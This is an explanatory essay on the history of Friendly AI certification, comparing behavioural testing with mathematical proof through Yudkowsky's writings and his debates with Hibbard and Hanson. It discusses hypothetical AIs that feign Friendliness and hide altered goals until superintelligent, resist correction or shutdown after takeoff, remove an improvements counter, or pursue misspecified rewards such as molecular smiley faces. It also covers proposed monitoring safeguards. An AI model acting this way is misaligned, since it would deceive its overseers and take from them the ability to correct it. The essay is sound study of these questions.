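# Mathematical proof instead of testing as the standard for certifying Friendly AI

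## Friendly AI and two ways of checking a machine

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence, possibly far smarter than people, with goals that its designers have chosen to benefit humanity. The term also covers the study of how to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea and developed it at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit. The institute's writers expected such a machine to improve itself by rewriting its own code. They concluded that nobody could certify it as safe by watching its behavior while it was still weak, and they wanted something closer to a mathematical proof that its goals would survive the rewriting. Researchers have since disputed whether proof can provide that assurance and whether testing is as inadequate as the institute thought.

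Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself. It later turned from building such a machine to studying the dangers, as Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, though it is unclear when. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. Its mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

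### What "Friendly" meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the first long treatment of Friendly AI. It defined Friendly AI by its behavior, as AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The definition covered any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including AIs "perhaps far beyond" that level. A designer therefore could not rely on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because such safeguards might work well for a while and would then fail completely. The capital F marked a technical term and did not imply any particular mechanism inside the machine, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

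By 2010 the emphasis had shifted to a machine's motivations. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". This property is usually called goal stability. It is harder to check than present behavior, which an observer can watch, because it concerns what will happen to the machine's goals through a long series of changes it has not made yet.

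### Why a machine would rewrite itself

The expectation that machines will improve themselves goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Burden quotes. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky gave the name "seed AI" to a system designed from the start to understand and improve itself.

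Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms would differ from earlier kinds of progress. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved technology, but in each case the thing doing the improving stayed roughly constant, whereas the AI would be improving itself. He compared the difference to that between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. An investor who spends the interest collects it at a steady rate, for a total of y = mt, where t is time and m the rate of return. One who buys more bonds with it gets dy/dt = my, so the holding grows as e^(mt). Yudkowsky expected self-improvement of this kind either to peter out quickly or to accelerate rapidly. It would keep a pace that people could follow only if the returns on each improvement diminished at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

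A reader objected under the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. This is true of the equation, since the doubling time is about 0.69/m and could be an hour or a decade. Yudkowsky's case for speed relied more on other arguments. An AI might suddenly acquire far more computing power by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers. Processors already ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He also granted that nobody could calculate the course of such a process in advance, so the prediction of a fast rise was a judgement.

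Another commenter doubted that an AI could improve itself. Its code might be short and already well tuned, and most of its mind might consist of a vast number of learned connections that it understood no better than its makers did. The commenter allowed that such an AI might still build a better successor. A third replied that building a successor amounts to much the same thing as self-improvement. For Friendly AI, self-modification therefore includes both an AI rewriting its own code and an AI building a successor to replace it, and the AI's goals have to be preserved in either case.

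### Takeoff and the end of correction

Takeoff is an AI's rise from roughly human ability to far greater ability through repeated self-improvement, after which people can no longer correct it. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary describes a "hard" takeoff as one that takes days or hours.

Yudkowsky considered this the most likely course of events, but he had a second reason to plan for it, which he illustrated with a toll bridge. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted designers of Friendly AI to be cautious in the engineer's way. His rule was "Get it right the first time", meaning that the first version to exceed human ability must contain no error from which people cannot recover. This replaced the assumption, which ordinary futurists considered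 careful, that somebody could always shut down a first version that went wrong.

Before takeoff, programmers can stop the machine, edit it and restart it. After takeoff, in Yudkowsky's default scenario, the AI has reached the limits of technology and has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. If it is also certain that its goals are correct, it has a motive to resist attempts to change them. Yudkowsky and colleagues feared in 2010 that the first AI able to do AI research as well as people might become superintelligent so quickly that researchers and policy-makers would not have time to develop adequate safety measures.

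The argument depends more on the loss of control than on the speed of the AI's rise. If the rise took ten years and people could intervene throughout, they could find and repair faults, as they do with aircraft and operating systems, and the case for demanding certainty in advance would be much weaker. But if repair becomes impossible after some point, people must have evidence that the AI is safe before that point, whether from tests or from proof.

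### What a test can establish

Behavioural testing means judging a system by a sample of what it does in chosen situations. Computer scientists knew its limits long before anyone applied them to Friendly AI. Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated them in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, with the multiplication instruction of a computer at his university. The machine multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. It could perform about 2^14 (some 16,000) a second, so trying them all would have taken about 30,000 years.

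Dijkstra acknowledged that the machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime. But programmers write "multiply x by y" without knowing which numbers x and y will hold, so they need the multiplier to be right for any pair. If they don't look at how it works inside, they can only check it by trying inputs, and Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence."

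Current processors multiply 64-bit numbers, so there are 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. A year of testing at that speed would cover about 3 × 10^16 pairs. If a fault affected one pair in 10^20, the processor would give wrong answers for more than three billion billion pairs, but a year of random tests would have only about one chance in 3,000 of finding any of them.

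If a multiplier gave the right answer for a year of random pairs, an engineer could still be 95 per cent confident that it gets fewer than one pair in 10^16 wrong, which is ample for most purposes. But that figure holds only if later inputs resemble the test inputs, and the institute's complaint was that takeoff would break this condition. The system must also not be trying to pass the tests. That is true of a multiplier, but an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop.

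### What a proof can establish

A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which a simple program can check every step. It can cover all 2^128 cases without trying each one because it is based on how the multiplier is built.

A simple circuit that does long multiplication in binary shows how. It keeps a running total T, which starts at 0, and two numbers A and B, which start as the inputs a and b. If B is odd, the circuit adds A to T. It then doubles A and halves B, dropping any remainder, and repeats these steps until B is 0. The final value of T is the answer. For 6 × 5, (T, A, B) starts at (0, 6, 5) and becomes (6, 12, 2), then (6, 24, 1), then (30, 48, 0).

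The proof follows one quantity, T + A × B. At the start it equals a × b, since T is 0. If B is even, the step leaves T alone and turns A × B into 2A × B/2, which is the same number. If B is odd, the step moves one A out of the product and into the total:

T + A × B = (T + A) + 2A × (B − 1)/2

So no step changes the quantity. A 64-bit B reaches 0 after at most 64 halvings. The quantity is then T, so T must equal a × b. The proof covers every pair of inputs with two cases, even and odd.

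Multipliers in real chips are more complicated and need far longer proofs, which engineers write with the help of software. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. A checking program would catch errors that a human reader would miss.

The design matters because no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program multiplies correctly. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers get around this limit by deliberately choosing designs they can understand. Dijkstra had already argued that programmers should stop looking for ways to verify arbitrary programs and write only the kind they can reason about. Proof in this sense is a constraint on how people build a machine, not an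 inspection of the finished product. That constraint is heavy for an AI, particularly if most of its mind turns out to be learned connections.

### The specification

Every such proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do. For the multiplier it was "T ends up equal to a × b". A proof can be valid and still fail to guarantee the intended behavior if its specification or axioms are wrong, and this can happen even with multiplication. The product of 2^63 and 2 is 2^64, which takes 65 bits, so a circuit that keeps only the lowest 64 bits returns 0. If the specification is "return the lowest 64 bits of the product", the circuit can be proven correct, even though 0 is the wrong answer for a user who expected the full product.

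The proof above assumed as axioms that the circuit adds correctly and that T and A have room to grow. It also didn't allow for radiation flipping a bit partway through. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought this kind of assumption acceptable for an AI because code runs in the "almost perfectly deterministic" surroundings of a computer chip. This was why they hoped strong guarantees were possible.

The specification was the greater difficulty. One of Yudkowsky's quick summaries of Friendliness in 2001 included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he said the summary would make sense to his fellow humans but not to an early AI. A prover cannot use such a phrase until somebody defines each word in it. In 2006 Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where the code does not do what its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, where they have set out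 to build the wrong thing. Proof guards against technical failure, but if the specification contains a philosophical mistake, the proof will certify a machine that carries out that mistake.

By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues at the institute had given up on guaranteeing how an AI's dealings with the world would turn out, and hoped instead to guarantee what it was trying to do. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could have established by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Similarly, one might try to prove only that an AI's goals stay the same as it rewrites itself. This is a much smaller specification than "benefits humanity", and it may be possible to write down. But an AI that met it would preserve bad goals as reliably as good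 ones, so somebody would still have to get the goals right at the start.

The advantage of testing is that people can often recognise bad behaviour they could not have defined beforehand. But this helps only in the cases they try, and only while they can still act on what they see. Which of the two methods, if either, could certify a Friendly AI before takeoff?

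## Creating Friendly AI, 2001: safeguards without proof

In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers of a Friendly AI would make mistakes, perhaps including fundamental philosophical ones. He relied mainly on designing the AI to help them find and repair those mistakes, rather than on proof or testing. Much of *Creating Friendly AI* describes how to do this, and the tests and precautions in it were additions to that design.

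The central idea was that the AI should be uncertain about its own goals. If it regards its present goals as a best guess at what Friendliness means, it can treat a programmer's correction as evidence and has no reason to resist. Yudkowsky gave an example in which an AI considers an action 90 per cent likely to be Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmers mistakenly object in 9 of those. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and they object in 9,000 of those. Once the AI hears an objection, the probability that the action is unFriendly is 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 per cent, and the AI drops the plan.

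This works only while the AI believes that its programmers know better than it does. Yudkowsky also thought it would not be enough during a takeoff, because a superintelligence that could predict everything its programmers might say would learn almost nothing from hearing it. He therefore wanted the AI to be able to judge people's reasoning in building it as they did, and to correct the design of its goal system as well as its goals.

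### Checks on the AI's own plans

"Layered mistake detection" was meant to catch ordinary mistakes by a well-meaning AI. Yudkowsky imagined one about to drop a refrigerator from a third-storey window. Even if it wants to avoid hurting people, it must know that heavy objects fall and cause injuries, and it must realise that this action needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. Tracing every consequence of every option would take too much computing power, so the AI would first draw up a plan using quick rules of thumb, which would catch some problems. It would then check the complete plan for steps that might have large or irreversible effects. If it found any, it would look further ahead for disasters before acting.

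The check could miss a large action made up of many small ones. An AI might wipe its memory without ever deciding to, through a million decisions that each cleared a 64-kilobyte block and were too minor to trigger the check. Yudkowsky expected any AI capable of real harm to have outgrown this problem. In case it hadn't, he suggested sampling its small decisions at random to look for unexpected patterns.

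These checks were part of the AI's normal operation, and people could not use them to certify it in advance. They would reveal plans that conflicted with the AI's own goals, but if those goals had gone wrong, the checks would help the AI pursue them competently.

### Wisdom tournaments

Yudkowsky proposed the wisdom tournament as a test of how an AI would cope with problems that nobody had foreseen. If programmers build in a safeguard against a known problem, the AI's success with that problem is little evidence of how it would handle unknown ones. So the AI would simulate what it would have done without the safeguard. If the simulated version failed, the AI would look for a general way of thinking that would have prevented the failure, and that it could have had without already knowing the answer. Harder rounds would add unreliable hardware, false information, bad moral advice and even "an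 instinct to kill and destroy".

Running an altered copy of the AI with such an instinct would be dangerous, and Yudkowsky admitted he wasn't sure how to avoid this. His best idea was for the AI to imagine the copy's thoughts while keeping them separate from its own, so that it could stop if the copy began planning to escape. The first layer of monitoring would be strong enough that it should never fail, and a much stronger layer would back it up. If the first layer ever did fail, the programmers should give up on tournaments, perhaps permanently.

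He thought only a mature AI could do all this safely, but then the AI would be running its own test and reporting the result. A tournament might make an honest AI more robust, but it would be poor evidence that the AI wasn't pretending.

### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky wrote that if a mature AI's goals went wrong, it would probably realise that its best course was to feign Friendliness and hide the change until it became superintelligent. In that case, its behaviour would not reveal that its goals had changed.

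As a safeguard, *Creating Friendly AI* proposes running the AI on fully deterministic hardware and recording every input, with its exact timing, in storage that nobody can alter. Programmers could then reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. Suppose the AI decided on a Tuesday to hide its intentions and had finished hiding them by Wednesday. Somebody who examined it on Thursday might find nothing wrong, but the recording would let people return to Tuesday's state years later and use better tools to look for the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions". To escape detection, the AI would have to hide its plan from tools that nobody had yet invented.

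This method inspected the AI's thoughts rather than a sample of its actions. A complete replay would also show, with near certainty, whether anything unrecorded had entered the machine. But that would verify only the AI's inputs, and somebody would still have to recognise a bad goal inside the AI. They would have to do so before takeoff, which makes the unlimited time for searching much less useful than it sounds.

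A complete replay of the AI's life would take as much computing as the AI had used in that time, and people would have to write the analysis tools without its help. The institute did not expect to be able to afford this at the start. Yudkowsky proposed a cheaper version, in which the AI, while still Friendly, would help build a subsystem that wrote readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to tamper-proof storage. This would work only if the AI's wish to hide something appeared in the summary, in a form a person could recognise, before the AI acted on it.

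### Precautions for an unexpected takeoff

The remaining precautions were for a takeoff that began before anyone was ready. Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised and improved its own rules of thumb. He thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching it on with nothing in place to guide a takeoff if one followed. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, physicists took seriously the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they eventually wrote a paper with the calculations.

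Yudkowsky recommended an "improvements counter" for any self-improving program, however primitive. In one example, a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, and the count of unapproved improvements returns to zero when the programmers approve them at the end of each day. If the count reaches 10,000, the program might send the programmers a first alert. At 50,000, it stops improving itself and waits for them. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the count after every improvement because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

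The counter would reveal sudden growth whether or not the AI was Friendly. It would miss a takeoff that took only a few very good improvements or finished within the first 50,000. Yudkowsky still thought it offered most of the benefit for little work.

A more advanced AI might notice the counter and remove it, perhaps thinking it was a bug. Such an AI would have to slow down because it agreed that growing too far without supervision could damage its goals. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" while an AI capable of takeoff held back so that its programmers could catch up.

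### How sure the designers had to be

None of these safeguards required a proof that the AI's goals would last. Yudkowsky dismissed provable designs in his discussion of goal systems, quoting a "Law of Pragmatism" from his earlier writing: any form of thinking with a provably correct implementation "is too simple to contribute materially to intelligence." He wrote that people who worried about the lack of a foolproof formula for preventing mistakes "may have to be satisfied with abstract arguments" that the programmers would deal with such problems as they arose.

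*Creating Friendly AI* proposed comparing risks to decide whether to launch an AI. The AI should be less likely to go wrong than a human mind copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence. If it was not obviously that safe, the designers should launch it only if the benefit of waiting for a better AI was small compared with the danger of waiting, since nanotechnological weapons, biological warfare or somebody else's AI might destroy humanity in the meantime. For example, they should launch if another year of work would cut the AI's chance of failure from 5 to 4 per cent but carry a 10 per cent chance of some other catastrophe.

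This fits awkwardly with "Get it right the first time". Yudkowsky wanted a design with a large margin of safety, so that its Friendliness would survive radiation errors and programming mistakes. In the best case, he wrote, the designers would reach a point where they could not expect any feasible test to find a remaining catastrophic error. But that standard still relies on testing, which, as Dijkstra had pointed out, can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain.

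### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had also written a book on making AI safe. In May 2003, his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked both *Creating Friendly AI* and a shorter set of guidelines based on it. He complained that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. *Creating Friendly AI* did not settle the matter either, because its definition of Friendliness depended on what human minds have in common beneath their individual personalities, and only a superintelligence could work that out. Until one did, the programmers would choose what the AI learned to value.

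Hibbard worried mainly that corporations would build the most powerful AIs for profit, that governments would build them for political and military power, and that vague terms would let both define Friendliness to suit themselves. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with a government agency to monitor AI development. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable.

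Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), came the next day. He rejected the political argument, saying that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He also doubted that officials could tell from an AI's design whether it was safe. Hibbard answered that people already expect officials to regulate the safety of nuclear power plants, and that he had never claimed regulation would be simple. This is a fair answer to the general complaint about governments, but it leaves open what an inspector should look for in an AI, which nobody knew at the time.

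Yudkowsky conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* left terms undefined. He called it "confessedly incomplete" and found it alarming that he did not yet have the full specification. A finished theory would have to use only things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI could perform. He feared that somebody would get the definitions wrong and build an AI that did not do what they expected.

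A proof is impossible if a term it depends on is undefined. Under one guideline, the AI was to judge the "validity or invalidity" of the factors that had led to its creation. Suppose a designer tries to prove that after every self-modification the AI will keep only goals with valid origins. In the multiplier proof, each step preserved T + A × B, which anybody can calculate. No calculation separates valid origins from invalid ones, so the designer cannot begin the proof. If the designer instead defines "valid" as whatever the AI judges to be valid, the proof may become easy, but it is worthless because an AI whose judgement had gone wrong would also satisfy the definition.

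### From persuasive arguments to proof

In a blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that they would have been fatal, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had considered the risk of a fundamental mistake and had argued carefully for pressing ahead without full knowledge. He now saw that however good his arguments were, they would not have changed the outcome.

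He also gave up comparing himself with others. "I was not being graded on a curve," he wrote, and even the best available project could end in disaster. This undercuts the 2001 standard, under which an AI could be safe enough to launch because the alternatives were worse. He concluded that the only rule that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

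*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of Yudkowsky's retrospective posts, describes a clever reason he found in 1997 not to define "intelligence" or "morality" precisely, which was that earlier thinkers' definitions had missed the point. He still thought researchers could use vague ideas while looking for better ones, but said nobody should build a superintelligence on them, even if they were the best available.

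The argument is persuasive about the danger of acting on a best guess, but much less clear about what should replace one. Yudkowsky did not say in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that proof was the way to "know positively", or how much evidence would be enough. One commenter on the post objected that similar reasoning could hold up any powerful technology until someone showed it to be completely safe, which is virtually impossible. Another, the AI researcher Shane Legg, thought a group that solved Friendliness first would probably lose the race to build AI. Yudkowsky's rule also ignores the harm that waiting could do, which he had taken into account in 2001. A careful project's refusal to proceed protects nobody if a more reckless project launches first.

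He wrote this account from memory about six years after the event, and he warned in the companion post that he did not trust his reconstruction of his old ideas. The messages and papers of the time suggest that the change came in stages. In May 2003 he asked for a complete specification, but his reply to Hibbard did not mention proof. A year later, in *Re: A conversation on Friendliness* (2004), a correspondent on SL4, the mailing list where much of this discussion took place, quoted him discussing which properties an AI could maintain "by mathematical proof". He limited these to the behaviour of things the AI controlled almost completely, such as its own transistors.

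His attitude to directed evolution, which improves programs by repeated mutation and selection, changed over the same period. In 2001 he advised against it but thought a project with enough precautions "would probably work out okay". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he gave it as an example of how to wipe out humanity, because it does not keep a system aimed at a fixed target as the system changes.

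By October 2004 Yudkowsky was discussing what a self-rewriting program must prove before it replaces its own proof checker. In January 2005 his *Technical definitions of FAI* made provable limits on self-improvement part of the definition of the problem. The demand for proof therefore seems to have emerged between May 2003 and May 2004, at least six months after the realisation he later described. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard acknowledged that the newer theory had removed the undefined terms he had complained about. He called the planned proof that an AI's main goal would never change "an interesting idea", but noted that the institute had published no details. In June 2006, in an announcement quoted in Hibbard's response, Yudkowsky asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to his new chapter on AI and global risk.

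## The tank classifier: why passing tests was not enough

The new chapter was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky (2008) eventually published in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, he argued that an AI could pass every test its programmers gave it and still be disastrous after takeoff. He introduced the argument with a story about tanks.

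### The story and what the test measured

In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each kind until it labelled them all correctly. The network might have just memorised those photographs, so the researchers tested it on the other 100, and it labelled every one correctly. They gave the network to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

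The researchers' test was strong evidence that the network was not guessing, since a program that guessed would have had less than one chance in 10^30 of labelling all 100 photographs correctly. As with the multiplier, they could be 95 per cent confident of a low error rate, in this case under 3 per cent, provided that later photographs resembled the ones in the test. The Pentagon's did not, and the network got about half of them wrong. Statisticians call the required condition "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., which means that each new case must come, independently of the others, from the same population as the test cases.

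Yudkowsky said in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal and that he had found no first-hand report of it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online history of the story, concludes that it almost certainly never happened as people tell it. Depending on the version, the tanks are American or Soviet, and the network relies on clouds, shadows, trees or how the film was developed. One person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

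The tank story most likely began with a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, said that the picture with tanks was obviously sunny and the one without tanks was cloudy, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He told Yudkowsky about this in 2013. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and the researchers who probably gave the talk had studied a way of processing photographs that removes overall brightness.

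The story is therefore an illustration, not evidence of how often such failures happen. The Pentagon exposed the fault by trying different photographs, and the researchers could then have taken new ones in mixed weather, so a better test would have been enough. But Yudkowsky thought that for an AI approaching takeoff, nobody could run an equivalent test until it was too late to use the result.

### From tanks to smiles

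Yudkowsky took his example from a 2001 article by Hibbard. Hibbard proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful AIs as their basic values, so that the AIs would be rewarded when people were happy. Yudkowsky asked whether such a recogniser would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

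While the AI is weak, it can get more smiles only by pleasing people, for example by doing the tasks they set it, so its goal appears to the programmers to be making people happy. Suppose it later learns to build objects atom by atom, and that a smiley face takes a million atoms. Twelve grams of carbon would then make about 6 × 10^17 faces, or 75 million per person alive. If the AI counts these the same as human smiles, it has almost no reason to keep pleasing people. Its goal has stayed the same, and it need not have hidden anything from the programmers, but it now has a far more productive way to get smiles.

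This makes the argument separate from the earlier worry that an AI might feign Friendliness, because tests could mislead the programmers of a perfectly open AI too. The argument has four premises:

1. Programmers can test and correct an AI only while they are more capable than it is.
2. Takeoff puts the AI in situations it has never met and gives it options it has never had.
3. Good behaviour before that change is compatible with many different goals, and some of those goals lead to disaster afterwards.
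4. After the change, the AI can resist correction.

If all four are true, passing tests before takeoff does not show that the AI will be safe afterwards, and nobody will be able to fix a fault that appears only after takeoff.

The argument depends most on the change in the AI's circumstances. Good behaviour in a test nearly always has more than one possible explanation, but this is usually harmless. Two calculators may work on different principles, which doesn't matter if they agree on every sum that people actually do. Similarly, an AI that values smiley faces does no harm while it can get smiles only from people. The ability to resist correction makes a fault permanent, but the fault might never matter if the AI's circumstances stayed the same.

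The programmers could catch some faults by testing the AI in a simulated world where it seemed to have great power. But they could simulate only the options they had thought of, and much of a superintelligence's advantage would lie in options that nobody had thought of. The test would also work only if the AI mistook the simulation for the real world, which becomes less likely as it becomes more intelligent.

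### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard replied to the draft on 5 June 2006, beginning a ten-day exchange. He complained that he had never proposed anything like the Army's network. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He had also changed his proposal in a 2004 paper, where he suggested that the AI should keep learning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward, while a separate learning process worked out how to make people happy.

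Hibbard's general objection was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act, is a framework and not a particular algorithm. He thought it broad enough to include evolution and the scientific method, so in his view the failure of one primitive network showed nothing about the rest. In *Reply to AIRisk*, published on his web page, Hibbard (2006) also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

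Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way somebody wants. A program can tell a photograph of a tank from one of an empty forest because the pixels differ, but the pixels don't determine which photograph is the good example.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned from 15 pictures. Three were smiles, which the programmers labelled "plus", and the other 12 were dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". After becoming superintelligent, the AI meets two more human smiles and three molecular smiley faces, along with various animals, boats, galaxies and tiny factories. One rule classifies only the two human smiles as "plus", while another also includes the smiley faces. Both rules fit all 15 original pictures, so classifying those correctly does not show which rule the AI has learned. He thought greater intelligence would not solve the problem,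 and that a network the size of a planet, trained on the same tank photographs, would have failed in the same way.

Programmers could add smiley faces to the training pictures and label them "minus". That would deal with smiley faces, but only because Yudkowsky had thought of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with anything, so nobody gets the chance to correct it for doing so. Once it can, an enormous number of molecular smiles would far outweigh people's frowns.

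In his last message, Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on each other to classify things the same way. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do so too, and that everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human. He was surely right that a superintelligence would know what people meant by "smile", but it would act on that knowledge only if its goals required it to. Yudkowsky's chapter had anticipated this reply. He wrote that the code is the AI, so programmers do not hand the AI its code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing.

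Programmers could try to build an AI whose goal was to do what they meant. Yudkowsky thought this was possible in principle, but that the goal was hard to define. If it were defined as making the programmers as satisfied as possible with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains. Hibbard's newer design has a similar problem. His AI would keep learning, which gives people more chances to correct it than a recogniser fixed in advance. But Yudkowsky asked what the AI would count as people's agreement, and imagined it counting tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" During testing, the sounds of approval come only from people who do approve, so the programmers cannot tell whether the AI values their judgement or just those sounds.

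Hibbard had also asked Yudkowsky either to show that reinforcement learning must fail in general or to attack a stronger version of the proposal. He described one whose refinements included having the AI treat a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky dismissed these refinements as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and did not show that reinforcement learning must fail in general. He repeated his side of the argument in an August 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*.

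Hibbard had a point. Yudkowsky had shown that an AI with disastrous goals could pass the tests, but not that an AI trained in this way would probably have such goals. Answering that question partly requires experiments, and in 2006 nobody had an AI capable enough for them, though developers do now. Yudkowsky's argument still shows that passing the tests cannot certify an AI. Hibbard did not really claim otherwise. He thought his newer ideas were more likely to produce a friendly AI. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so he thought "more likely" was "about as good as it gets."

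### Testing at every stage

Neither man spent much of the exchange on whether the AI's circumstances would change suddenly. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, questioned whether they would in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff.

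If an AI's ability grows gradually, its programmers can test it at each stage before going on to the next. Each version encounters situations only slightly beyond those the previous one encountered. An AI that valued smiley faces might start making them as soon as it could, perhaps by printing them on paper. The programmers would then find out that something was wrong with its goals while they could still change them.

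Hanson thought that if all projects took the danger seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to keep track of progress. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did. Developers or insurers who feared such harm would then have a reason to run tests. The main remaining danger was that some project leaders would overestimate how well they controlled their AIs.

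Yudkowsky replied that this would not work. He said an AI had to keep its goals through a billion self-modifications, and that testing was no solution because the context was "not i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Hanson asked why watching AIs develop through near-human levels, and slowing down as needed, would reveal nothing useful about their later values. The book prints no answer from Yudkowsky under that post. Six days later, Yudkowsky listed his positions without arguing for them. One was that testing is "not sufficient to guarantee" that an AI has acquired the right values. This claim is easier to defend, since tests can be useful evidence without being a guarantee.

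Much of the debate concerned speed. Hanson estimated that for an unimportant AI to take over the world in a week, its abilities would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it only about a million times (2^20) more effective. He expected AIs to improve mainly by accumulating knowledge that many developers shared, so that no single project would get far ahead. In a 2011 summary quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought a takeover within weeks was quite unlikely. A blogger at Econlib (2016) later agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI might hide bad values until it was nearly certain of victory, but thought Hanson had won the argument about speed.

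Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's figures. He expected that bringing an AI to a critical point would take some years, and that the AI would then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it could build things atom by atom. In any case, he wrote, a two-year takeoff would support his argument as well as a one-week takeoff. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. That answer doesn't help much with testing, because even if secrecy kept outsiders away, the project's own programmers would still have two years to examine the AI.

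The programmers might struggle to keep up with the AI, though. A two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 operations one after another in a week, so an AI that they tested every Monday could have changed a great deal by the next test. Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to change itself haphazardly, possibly altering its goals, until it became skilled enough to preserve whatever goals it then had. Programmers who tested the AI before that point might be examining goals that were about to change, but if they waited until afterwards, they might be too late. Hanson's proposal to slow development would help, provided that every project slowed down.

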